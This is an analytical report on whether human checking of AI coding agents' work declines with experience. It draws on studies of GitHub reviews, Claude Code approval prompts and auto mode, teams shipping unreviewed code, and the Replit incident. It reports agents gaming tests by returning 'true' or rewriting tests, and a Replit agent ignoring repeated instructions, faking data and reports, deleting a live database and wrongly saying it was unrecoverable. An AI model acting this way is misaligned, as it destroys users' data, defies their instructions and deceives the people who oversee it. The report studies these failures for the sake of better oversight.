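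The bonuses made people rely on the AI much less. The control group accepted the AI's suggestion outright on 50.5 percent of images, compared with 13.0 percent in the group with a bonus on every image and 19.9 percent in the group with selective bonuses. Accuracy hardly changed, at 64.3, 63.2 and 65.3 percent respectively. Holstein and colleagues report these differences as significant, but with 60 people in each group, a difference of one percentage point could easily be due to chance.

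Some participants also got around the rule by choosing to solve an image themselves and then entering the answer the AI had suggested. The rate was 45 percent in the group with a bonus on every image and 17 percent in the control group. Some of these people must have honestly agreed with the AI, but others wrote that they had done it for the money. A company that rewards its engineers for leaving review comments could similarly get more comments without finding more bugs.

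Accuracy is the least dependable of the three outcomes. It improved with the mazes and puzzles but stayed the same with the invented creatures. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes a test closer to real checking work, in which raters verified facts in AI output. A bonus for correct ratings didn't significantly raise their accuracy, with or without an AI assistant, and didn't reduce overreliance. One version of the assistant that supplied search results and evidence improved accuracy without the bonus, but its benefit was not statistically significant with the bonus.

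All these experiments offered modest payments, mostly to people recruited online for tasks outside their expertise. Professionals have more to lose and usually know more about the subject, so they should benefit more from extra effort. A database engineer checking an AI's query can follow each step and see where it goes wrong, much like someone tracing a maze. If she has to approve a change to the company's tax calculations, she may, like Johnson's participants, spend longer on the decision without getting any better at spotting the error.

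## How reviewers and users of coding agents change with experience

Participants in the experiments with AI advice each made a few dozen decisions. A developer who uses coding agents makes similar decisions hundreds of times when reviewing pull requests or answering approval prompts.

An agent that submits a pull request has changed a separate copy of the code, and the main version stays the same until someone merges the changes. Before the merge, reviewers can attach *inline comments* to particular lines, request changes or approve. An approval prompt appears earlier, while the agent is working, and the agent acts as soon as the user allows it. A reviewer can take a day over a pull request, and a team can usually undo a bad merge, but a user who allows a command that deletes a database may be unable to recover the data.

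### Repeat reviewers on GitHub

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 11,429 reviews of pull requests that coding agents submitted to projects on the code-hosting site GitHub during seven months of 2025. The 400 reviewers had each reviewed at least ten of the agents' pull requests. Every project had at least 100 stars, which users give to projects they like or want to follow.

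| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Only commented (the remainder) | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The rise of 14.5 percentage points in approval compares the two extremes and gives more weight to people who reviewed a lot. Yu and colleagues also split each person's reviews into an early and a late half. When everyone counted equally, approval rose from 30.5 percent in the early half to 36.6 percent in the late half. Approval rose for 52 percent of reviewers, fell for 28 percent, and didn't change for the rest.

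These are rates per review, not per pull request. A reviewer who comments twice on a pull request and then approves it has an approval rate of one in three. If the next pull request needs only one comment before approval, the rate rises to one in two, even though the reviewer approved both pull requests. Shorter discussions could therefore explain some of the increase, perhaps because the agents needed less correction or because the reviewers raised fewer problems.

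The number of inline comments fell by 22 percent. The drop was largest among reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten points, who wrote 0.48 fewer comments per review. Those with a stable rate wrote about as many as before. Yu and colleagues argue that people who had only gained confidence in the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely. They therefore favour *habituation* as the explanation, in which people pay less attention to something because they have seen it many times. But comments are a poor measure of inspection, because someone who reads a flawless change line by line may have nothing to write.

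### Ruling out other explanations

To test whether reviewers had become more lenient about all code, Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of pull requests written by people in the same projects. Reviewers' approval of people's work fell from 37.8 percent in January 2025 to 29.1 percent in June. Their approval of agents' work was 30.7 percent in January, but by June it was about ten points higher than their approval of people's work.

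General leniency can't explain that, but better agents could. The comparison also follows the whole pool of reviewers month by month, because only 26 individuals had enough reviews of agents' work in both periods. It's unclear why approval of people's work fell. If developers had started giving agents the easy changes, the ones they still wrote themselves would have been harder to approve.

Date is a harder problem. The main agents all received updates during 2025, so a reviewer's later reviews came after more practice but also involved newer agents. Yu and colleagues tried to separate these effects by predicting each person's approvals from both the date and the number of reviews the person had already done. Experience predicted approval, while the date added almost nothing. However, any one reviewer's experience rises with the date, and the median reviewer had only 17 reviews, which is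 very little data for telling the two effects apart.

The typical size of the agents' pull requests didn't shrink, so shorter changes don't explain why reviewers approved more. But size is a poor measure of quality, since a 60-line change can be correct or badly wrong.

Among people who reviewed more than one agent, approval rose by similar amounts for Codex (9.4 points), Copilot (9.8) and Devin (8.7). Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewers had changed, rather than that one agent had improved. Confidence based on the quality of each agent's work might have grown less evenly, because *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that developers reverted Codex's merged pull requests at about half the rate for human work, and Devin's at about 1.3 times the human rate. This is only a hint, because Yu and colleagues had just 75 reviewer-agent pairs, and the two studies may cover different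 projects and months.

The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review also rose, from 3.9 hours in reviewers' early halves to 13.5 hours in their late ones. This measure includes the time a pull request spends waiting, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers read more closely. If an agent opens a pull request at six in the evening and a reviewer approves it after a 20-second glance at half past seven the next morning, the recorded time is 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues consider longer queues the best explanation for the increase.

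### Other records of code review

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports what seems to be the opposite trend. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests in the sample had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to nearly 14 percent, the usual rate for pull requests written by people.

Agarwal and colleagues say this conflicts with the result from Yu and colleagues, but both could be right, because one study measured whether anyone reviewed a change and the other measured how people behaved when they did. For example, a project that started requiring approval for every agent's pull request might get many more reviews, with less content in each.

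Agarwal and colleagues also warn that such trends can reverse with reasonable changes to the analysis. The results depend heavily on whether the developer who set the agent to work counts as an independent reviewer. That developer was the only person to examine 40.1 percent of agents' pull requests, while 21.5 percent of human pull requests had no independent reviewer.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses internal records from a mid-sized software firm, which include some information about what happened after code was merged. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the firm was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and each reviewer was handling about twice as many.

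| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The median reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment. Even so, the share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the codebase. He and colleagues see these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they caution that both measures miss many defects.

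Experience may have had little to do with the decline in comments at this company. Reviewers had twice as much to read, and an automated tool had usually reviewed the code too.

### Claude Code users who turn off the prompts

The best data on how users' handling of approval prompts changes with experience come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which covers people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent.

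Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. People with around ten sessions interrupted it in 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users did so in around 9 percent. (A turn lasts from the user's instruction until Claude stops.) Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to letting Claude work and stepping in when necessary, and that the interruptions indicate "some form of active monitoring".

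This is plausible, since watching an agent's overall progress may reveal more than reviewing its commands one at a time. But some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals, because users with automatic approval have to interrupt the agent to stop a bad action that they could otherwise have refused at the prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also be attempting harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the prompts are on by default, so new users start with them regardless of preference.

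Users often interrupted Claude for reasons other than catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32 percent. Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 percent, and the user already had enough help to continue alone in 7 percent.

The most experienced users were also unusually heavy users. Someone who joined in late September would have needed about five sessions a day to reach 750 before the study appeared. Such people may have been more willing to let an agent run freely from the beginning, so the increase may partly reflect who kept using the product so heavily.

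Anthropic has some evidence that users were right to give Claude Code more freedom. Among Anthropic's own staff, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. However, Claude itself judged which sessions had succeeded.

### Why users approve 97 percent of requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. The company says this suggests that many people click through by reflex. The approval rate alone can't establish this, because a user who studied every request would also approve 97 percent if that share were harmless.

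Users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude presented. They may save their attention for plans because one decision there can determine an hour of work. But rejecting a plan is also an ordinary way to ask for a different approach, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the user found an error.

Better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

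An improving agent can't explain that decline, because the command was dangerous whenever it appeared. But the testers were working in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and L in the checking inequality was close to zero. Fifty harmless requests in a row also gave them some reason to expect another harmless one. If the people who got through 50 prompts were the ones who had been hurrying all along, the figures would exaggerate how much any individual's attention fell.

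Anthropic released these results to explain a change to its product. From 14 August, new sessions on several subscription plans would start in *auto mode*, in which an AI classifier examines each action and blocks those that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. In the experiment, the classifier blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands. Anthropic argued that the prompts heavily burdened users, that the classifier was safer than typical manual review, and that Claude could work longer without interruptions.

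The company also has a commercial interest in the change, because it sells Claude Code and benefits when customers give the tool more work. It advertises that auto mode users at business customers produce about 25 percent more pull requests. This commercial interest is a reason to be careful with its comparison between people and the classifier. However, the finding that people miss dangerous commands after many prompts agrees with older research on security warnings. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that constant requests tire people out, but pointed to the 11 percent of commands that the classifier missed. He also wanted more independent confirmation that auto mode stops attacks hidden in the material an agent reads.

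Some experienced users may ignore prompts because they have learned that reading them doesn't help much. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script could contain almost anything, so the d in the inequality is low even for a careful reader. A backup or a restricted workspace would protect the user better than reading such a prompt.

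Developers report both trusting agents more and paying less attention to them over time. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 developers and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 33.6 percent said they had become less careful with requests over time, and 31.8 percent said they watched an agent less once it had proved reliable. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may come from habit, tiredness or a deadline, so software shouldn't treat it as proof of what a user wants.

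### Justified confidence or habituation

Less checking is justified if the agent has improved so much that close reading no longer pays. In the inequality, p has fallen. With habituation, people read less because they are used to approving, and d falls whether or not the agent has improved. The two can look identical in records of code review, as these invented numbers show:

| | Serious errors per 100 pull requests | Share that reviewers catch | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
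|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10 | 60% | 6 | 4 |
| Better agent, same reading | 5 | 60% | 3 | 2 |
| Same agent, less reading | 10 | 30% | 3 | 7 |
| Slightly better agent, slightly less reading | 7 | 43% | 3 | 4 |

In all three later situations, reviewers catch half as many errors as at first, and they would probably write fewer comments and approve more often. However, the number of errors reaching users ranges from two to seven. Yu and colleagues could observe only the comments and approvals. They acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality, and that approving more often would be rational if the agents had improved.

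The errors that get through are more informative. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the steady rates of reverts and fixes are evidence against a large increase in such errors. But people could have paid less attention without causing an increase if the agent got slightly better, as in the last row, or if automated reviewers caught what people missed.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) reports that 4.5 percent of agents' merged work needed a verified fix within 30 days, 1.62 times the rate for human work. If the same was true in the projects that Yu and colleagues studied, reviewers there had little reason to be approving agents' pull requests more readily than people's by June 2025. But the figure only counts errors that got through review, so the higher rate could reflect worse code, weaker reviewing or both.

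To separate the explanations, researchers would need to measure p and d independently, both when reviewers are new to an agent and when they are experienced. They could estimate p by having experts audit a random sample of pull requests before anyone else reviews them. They could measure d by planting known errors in other pull requests, as dangerous commands were used to measure it for approval prompts.

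Even then, a fall in d would not prove that reviewers were making a mistake. As in the earlier sales script example, a thorough review may no longer be worth the effort once the AI makes fewer errors, and a quicker check makes sense. But a reviewer who starts skimming before the agent has improved gives up much of the benefit of a thorough review that is still worth the effort, however confident she feels.

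A heavier workload also raises c, because an hour spent on one pull request leaves less time for the others. If twice as many pull requests arrive, reviewers might be right to read each one less closely even if the agent hasn't improved, though the company would also have good reason to hire more reviewers or merge less code.

Reviewers can't easily tell from their own experience whether their confidence is justified. A short run of pull requests that look good is weak evidence of a low error rate, just as correct diagnoses were for the participants on the virtual ramp. The reviewer may also have missed errors in some of those pull requests.

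Both processes probably contribute. Agents improved a great deal over this period, which justifies checking their work somewhat less. The planted commands suggest that people also pay less attention with repetition, even when the danger stays the same. None of the data show how much each process contributes to the changes on GitHub or in Claude Code.

### Whether the decline depends on the stakes

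Neither Yu and colleagues nor Anthropic's autonomy study separated throwaway work from production work. Yu and colleagues pooled all their projects, although one with 100 stars could be a small game or an encryption library that banks use. Claude Code sessions could likewise involve a weekend project or a payment system. Anthropic's later study of about 400,000 sessions, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), could not measure whether people used or discarded the code from a session.

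The two datasets therefore suggest that scrutiny falls with experience, but they don't show that people fail to match it to the stakes. Suppose a developer approves every action by hand during her first month. She then turns on automatic approval for prototypes, which make up 40 percent of her sessions, and keeps approving by hand for the live product. She would fit Anthropic's trend while following the rule of thumb better than she did as a beginner.

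The company that He and colleagues studied sells its software to other businesses, so much of the code was presumably for production. The share of pull requests with a human comment still fell by almost half. The study has no throwaway projects for comparison, and it doesn't show whether reviewers kept commenting on the most dangerous changes.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers treat risky changes differently. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) identified 1,293 security-related pull requests in the collection that Yu and colleagues also used. These took longer to review than the agents' other pull requests, and projects merged a smaller share of them, which Siddiq and colleagues interpret as closer scrutiny. Again, though, the longer review times may be mostly waiting, and the lower merge rate could mean that agents are worse at security work.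 Rejection was also more strongly associated with complexity and wordiness than with security topics.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 70.1 percent of respondents said they paid more attention when work was important or risky, and 30.8 percent said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. Respondents could tick several statements, so those who left one unticked didn't necessarily disagree with it. Like the answers from safety-critical developers in Wu and colleagues' survey, these describe people's general habits, not what they did on a particular project.

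A better study would follow the same people on both prototypes and production code. If they came to check prototypes less but production code as much as before, experience would have sharpened the distinction they make between the two. If they came to check both less, until there was little difference between them, habit would have overridden the rule of thumb.

Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Because auto mode is the default, users have to recognise such a change and switch modes before it happens.

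## Whether production code still needs line-by-line reading

Developers who agree that production code needs the most checking disagree about whether a person still has to read it. Simon Willison, who has been programming for 25 years, changed his practice over 14 months and described the change on his blog as he went.

### How one developer stopped reading every line

In March 2025, Willison recommended vibe coding for experiments and low-stakes projects but called it "clearly a terrible idea" for a production codebase. He thought developers should understand any code they put their name to, ideally well enough to explain it to someone else. He also noted that most professional programming means changing existing systems, which is hard if nobody understands the code.

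By October he was running several coding agents at once. In *Vibe engineering* (2025), he gave careful production work that name, which he later replaced with "agentic engineering". The practice included automated tests, advance planning, documentation, thorough manual testing and "so much time on code review". Without tests, an agent might report that something worked when it had never tried it.

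In April 2026, Willison still thought vibe coding was fine if only its author would suffer from the bugs, but that anyone releasing the code to others should "take a step back" (*Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast*, 2026). He also thought that models released the previous November had crossed a threshold. Before then, an agent's code mostly worked but needed very close attention, whereas now the agent did what he asked almost every time.

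A month later, in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like* (2026), he said he no longer reviewed every line, "even for my production level stuff". His example was a small piece of a web service that runs a database query and returns the results. He was sure Claude Code would get this right, and he had it add tests and documentation. But he felt guilty and wondered whether it was responsible to use code he hadn't reviewed.

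He had lowered his estimate of p, the chance of a serious error, but he hadn't changed his view of the stakes, since the same post calls vibe coding for other people "grossly irresponsible". A lower p is a legitimate reason to check less, but it depends on what counts as an error. A query can return exactly the rows he asked for and still send them to someone who shouldn't see them. An agent's success at writing queries is only weak evidence that it will restrict who can see the results.

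### Agents compared with another team

Willison found some reassurance in his time as an engineering manager at larger companies, where he relied on software from other teams. If a team gave him a service for resizing images, he read the documentation, tried it on some images and started building on it. He looked at the code only if something went wrong, and he was starting to treat agents the same way.

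Nobody can read all the code they depend on, so the comparison holds to that extent. But the other team's engineers have presumably reviewed one another's work, and any other teams already using the service have been reporting its bugs. Nobody has reviewed or used code that an agent has just written unless Willison has. He is also responsible for that code, whereas the other team would have to fix its own image service.

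Another passage in the same post further weakens the comparison. Willison no longer finds good documentation and thorough tests very persuasive, because an agent can produce both in half an hour. He would rather know that somebody has used a program every day for two weeks. Newly written code can't meet that standard the way an established image service would.

Willison's own objection was that people on another team do good work partly to protect their professional reputations, but Claude Code has no such reputation and "can't take accountability for what it's done".

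Accountability may matter less for predicting quality than it seems, because a reputation is partly a record of past work, and an agent can have such a record. Willison said Claude Code had repeatedly done straightforward jobs well, but success on simple jobs is weak evidence of how it would do on a payment system. Accountability matters more after a failure, when a team that released a bad bug has to explain it and has a strong reason to prevent the next one. If an agent wrote the code, the developer using it has to explain the bug and prevent the next one. Anthropic has a reputation to protect, but a bug in one customer's product would barely affect it.

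### Normalization of deviance

Willison also saw an element of *normalization of deviance* in his own habits. The sociologist Diane Vaughan's term describes how an organisation gradually comes to treat a relaxed safety rule as normal because nothing bad has happened. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, discussed an essay by Johann Rehberger that applied the idea to AI, and gave the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* as an example. Engineers had found damaged seals in the shuttle's booster rockets after earlier flights, but those flights had returned safely, and NASA kept launching until a seal failed in 1986.

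Unlike in habituation, the rule itself changes, and people can follow the new rule attentively. This change is also a form of drift, because nobody has decided that the old level of safety was unnecessary.

A run of apparent successes is a weak guide to whether production code can go unread, as it was for reviewers of agents' pull requests. Willison wrote that each unmonitored success increases the risk that he will trust a model "at the wrong moment".

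However, reading less code isn't always deviance, since the old rule may have been right for older agents but too strict for new ones. Willison could check this by reading a random sample of the code he would otherwise skip and counting the serious errors. His posts show that an expert changed his standard, but he doesn't report doing this check, so we can't tell from them whether the change was safe.

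### Software that nobody reads

StrongDM, which makes security software that helps manage which users can access which services, went much further. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (2026), its co-founder Justin McCarthy describes a team that started in July 2025 and barred people from writing or reviewing code. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, observed that security software was the last thing he would expect anyone to build from unreviewed AI code.

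The team soon found that agents cheated on tests. If a test was narrow, an agent could pass it with code that always returned "true". In a permissions system, such code might pass a test of whether an authorised employee can open a file, while also letting everyone else open it. An agent could also rewrite a test to match faulty code.

StrongDM wrote *scenarios*, which describe what a user should be able to do from start to finish, and often stored them outside the codebase. Willison compared this to hiring an outside team of testers, because the agents writing the code can't see the scenarios it will be tested against. The team also had agents build working copies of Slack, Google Drive and other services that its software connects to. It can run thousands of scenarios an hour against these copies, including failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real services.

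These checks are more demanding than a quick read of a diff, and hiding the scenarios makes it harder for an agent to game them. But they can still miss problems that nobody thought to test for. StrongDM also measures success by "satisfaction", the share of test runs that would probably satisfy the user, which an AI model helps judge. This average is a poor summary for a permissions system because it doesn't show how serious the failures are. With a score of 99.9 percent, the remaining runs might only be slow, or they might let former employees read payroll files.

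McCarthy doesn't say how many defects reached customers or compare his results with reviewed code, so his account is evidence that a company can work this way, but not that the results are as safe as reviewed code. The method is also expensive, since McCarthy's benchmark is at least $1,000 a day per engineer in AI usage. Willison put that at $20,000 a month and said the method would interest him far less at that price.

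Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that StrongDM's approach upends how people assign responsibility for what software does, and that existing regulation isn't ready for it. If a reviewer approved a faulty change, an investigator can ask what the reviewer saw, but at StrongDM the investigator would have to ask who chose the scenarios and who decided they were enough.

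### The argument for ending mandatory review

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) makes the general case against requiring people to read code. Under its proposal, people would still approve high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable. Agents would approve the rest, including most new features and bug fixes.

Monperrus argues that human review was never very good at finding deep bugs, citing research at Microsoft which found that review's main value was in sharing knowledge and keeping code maintainable. Review also takes 10 to 15 percent of developers' working hours at large organisations. As agents produce more code, Monperrus argues, reviewers will either hold up the work or approve it without really reading it, which gives only an appearance of safety.

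The paper synthesises earlier research without adding new data, and some of its evidence is too weak for its conclusions. It cites the Microsoft research to support its claim that people rubber-stamp agents' code, but that research dates from 2015, long before coding agents. It also relies on SWE-bench, a test on which AI systems went from fixing under 2 percent of real software problems to fixing over 70 percent in about two years. But fixing a problem that someone has already reported is different from noticing an unreported one in a change that looks fine.

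Monperrus acknowledges that an AI reviewer may silently approve a change when an unsure person would speak up. It may also share blind spots with the model that wrote the code, and an attacker can hide instructions to the reviewer in the code. The paper's remedies include using several different models and training them to admit uncertainty.

The first of these problems also affects when people would step in. Under the proposal, they do so when a change crosses a set risk threshold or an agent reports that it is unsure. An overconfident agent wouldn't report that it was unsure, so its changes would reach a person only if they crossed the risk threshold.

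### A higher bar, met by machines

By June 2026, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, had gone eight months without writing code by hand (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code'*). In a September statement that Willison reproduced, Cherny wrote that production code should meet "a higher bar" when Claude writes it than when a person does. He said Anthropic tries to meet that bar with measures including many tests, automated code and security reviews, and daily *fuzzing*, in which a program feeds software unusual inputs to try to break it. He warned that without such safeguards, the code can become messy and hard to maintain.

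He didn't include human reading in his examples, so someone can hold production code to a higher standard than before and still read less of it. On the Claude Code team, an AI classifier decides, based on risk, whether each change needs approval from nobody, one person or two. Osmani, Lunt and Wang report that changes to some parts of the code always need a person. The team has written down its tiers, which most people leave unstated. But the system depends on the classifier recognising dangerous changes, and the one-line edit that would have broken authentication at Anthropic looked routine to the engineer who made it.

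The team also tries to limit the damage from errors that get through. Anthropic's employees use new features before customers do, the team releases features gradually, and engineers can quickly switch a feature off. These precautions lower L in the checking inequality, but they help less with a leak of private data, which nobody can undo.

Between June and September 2026, the number of changes merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40 percent. This is the best published evidence that a team can move most of the reading to machines without an obvious loss of quality, but it is limited. The total number of reverts may have risen, since twice as many changes with a 40 percent lower revert rate would mean 20 percent more reverts. Better models could also explain the improvement, and reverts don't include bugs that nobody has noticed.

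paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, objects that every AI reviewer in this process is Claude, which also writes most of the code. In the developer's own logs, a different model had reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed, and it found a serious bug in 29 of them. These are one person's records, and the changes may not have been typical. A second review by Claude might also have found some of the same bugs. But 29 out of 51 is too many to ignore, and it suggests that one AI review is a poor substitute for a careful reader.

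Tests can provide more independent evidence. Osmani (2026) recommends three kinds in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*. End-to-end tests run the whole program the way a customer would use it. Property tests check that a rule, such as "a refund never exceeds the payment", holds for many inputs. Differential tests compare the outputs of two versions that should behave identically.

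Having something to compare against helped when Jarred Sumner of Anthropic used Claude to rewrite Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in another programming language. The change added over a million lines, far more than anyone could sensibly review. Willison describes how Sumner relied on existing tests with a million checks, and on AI reviewers told to look for faults. When something went wrong, Sumner corrected the process that generated the code. The new version had been running inside Claude Code for nearly a month when Sumner published his account, and hardly anyone had noticed the switch.

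The Bun rewrite is strong evidence that some production code doesn't need line-by-line reading, but in that case the old program already defined what the new one should do. A team building a clinic's first booking system has no old version to compare it with, so someone has to work out what correct behaviour is.

### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026, Amazon appeared to tighten its review of AI-assisted code after its shopping site had four severe incidents in one week, including one that prevented customers from checking out for about six hours. According to *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, a Financial Times report, senior vice president Dave Treadwell told staff in a briefing note that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted changes.

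Amazon called reports of new approval requirements false and told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers don't need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. It also said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

Journalists' descriptions of the internal documents suggest a larger role for AI. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that an early version of a document for the meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone removed the reference before the meeting. Treadwell also wrote that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shopping site. Amazon may have considered a sign-off rule and not adopted it, or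 the note may have described something narrower. The public record doesn't show which, so the rule is poor evidence that Amazon went back to human review.

As reported, the rule also wouldn't match checking to the stakes very well. A junior engineer would need approval to use AI to change the colour of a button, while a senior engineer could use it to change the checkout without approval. Controlled friction for critical systems is closer to the rule of thumb.

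If Amazon's account is right, the one AI-related incident involved no AI-written code, so reading such code wouldn't have prevented it. The engineer needed to check whether the advice was up to date. A reviewer who knew the system might have recognised the mistake, but an automated check might also have caught it and limited the damage. Amazon blamed systems that let one error affect too much.

In another disputed case, GeekWire reports that Amazon's cloud division publicly rejected a claim that AI coding tools had caused at least two of its outages. Amazon suggested that misconfigured access controls were to blame, and that this could happen with any developer tool. It still confirmed adding safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems. This review checks who can change a live system, which is different from reading every line of code.

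### Whether other checks are replacing reading

Two claims are easy to confuse in this debate. One is that automated checks are replacing human reading, and the other is that people are checking less overall. Both involve fewer people reading code, but they have different consequences for users, as these invented numbers show:

| Checks on 100 serious errors | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and a careful human reader | 80 | 20 |
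| The same tests, with no reader | 50 | 50 |
| The same tests and an AI reviewer with the author's blind spots | 60 | 40 |
| Much better tests and an independent AI reviewer | 90 | 10 |

The evidence that other checks can replace line-by-line reading comes mainly from companies that have built expensive substitutes. StrongDM uses hidden scenarios and copied services, and Anthropic uses several layers of tests and reviews. InfoQ describes one change at Anthropic that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. Automated checking has grown elsewhere too. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites GitHub's figure of more than 60 million reviews by its Copilot tool, a tenfold increase in less than a year. But the number of reviews doesn't show how many errors they catch, and most of the AI reviewer's work at Anthropic was on code that predated the change.

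Evidence that checking is falling overall is harder to find, because few people write publicly about checks they have stopped doing. Willison is an exception. In October 2025 he used tests and did a lot of code review. By May 2026 he still used tests but had dropped some of the review, and he didn't mention replacing it. The agent also wrote the tests for the code in his example, which makes them a weaker check. Unless he has strengthened his other checks, he is checking less, though fewer errors may get through anyway because agents have improved.

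Human review also spreads knowledge of the code, which tests don't do. Osmani, Lunt and Wang count this as one of the two purposes of review. Monperrus thinks agents can provide explanations on demand, but accepts that teams may lose informal conversations. Armin Ronacher, a programmer quoted by Willison, argues that people discovered whether they still agreed about how a system worked by having to read a colleague's code and ask questions about it. Neither side offers measurements. Losing this knowledge would matter most when the agent can't fix a failure and somebody has to understand the code quickly.

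Smaller teams can stop reading code much more easily than they can copy the checks that are supposed to replace that reading. Osmani advises developers who work alone to rely on extensive automated tests, try the finished product themselves and read more of the code when the stakes are higher. For someone without StrongDM's budget or an old version of the software to test against, reading the riskiest parts of the code is still one of the cheapest checks available.

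## Prototypes that took on real users and data

Reading the riskiest parts of the code works only if someone knows which parts those are, and they can change when a program goes into production. In two well-documented incidents from 2025 and 2026, software that AI had built within days held other people's data before anyone had checked how well the data was protected.

### A contacts database on Replit

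Jason Lemkin is an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for people who build business software. In July 2025 he tried Replit, a service that writes apps with an AI agent and hosts them. He described his first days with it on SaaStr's blog. He built one app for fun, a rough copy of an existing AI product, and then started another that he hoped people would pay for. After two and a half days and $200 of credits, he thought the second app was 5 to 10 percent finished.

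In the same post, Lemkin gave his own version of the rule of thumb. He considered vibe coding perfect for prototypes, internal tools and learning, but he would still buy an established product if the software had to work when a company's biggest customer called at 3 a.m. So he knew that his second project needed more care than his first.

Lemkin's database held information about real people and companies while the app was still unfinished. Fast Company, quoted in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, reports that he was having the agent build a front end for a database of business contacts. SaaStr later counted 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles in it. The published accounts don't mention any paying customers.

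Lemkin checked the agent's work. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* follows his daily posts. On 17 July, the eighth day, he complained that the agent was covering up bugs with invented data and reports. He also repeatedly told it to stop changing the code, eleven times in capital letters, but Replit had no way to enforce these instructions.

The agent then deleted the database. Replit used a single database for the test and live versions of the app, though Lemkin had assumed they were separate. Reading the app's code line by line probably wouldn't have prevented the loss, because neither the shared database nor the deletion came from that code. He needed to find out what the agent could access and keep the real contacts somewhere else.

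A second error could have made the loss permanent. The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, and he seems to have believed it at first. As The Stack pointed out, Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that also reversed changes to the database. Looking this up would have taken a few minutes (c in the checking inequality) and could have saved the whole database (L).

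Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while Fast Company credits Replit. The lasting harm seems to have been small, and it fell mostly on Lemkin, who had spent more than 100 hours on the project. If the data had been stolen instead of deleted, a rollback wouldn't have helped the executives listed in the database.

It is less clear why the agent deleted the data. Press reports repeated that it had "panicked" when a search of the database came back empty, but this explanation came from the agent's own messages. It also wrote that it had destroyed "months of work", although Lemkin had been building the app for nine days. The contacts may have taken longer to collect. An agent's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, especially when the agent has just been wrong about whether the data was recoverable.

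Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable". He promised to separate test databases from live ones automatically, improve the rollback feature and add a mode that let users plan with the agent without letting it change anything. Replit also gave the agent access to the company's internal documentation so it could give correct advice about recovery. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that the separation soon went into beta testing. Replit says in its current documentation that the agent reads live data through a read-only copy.

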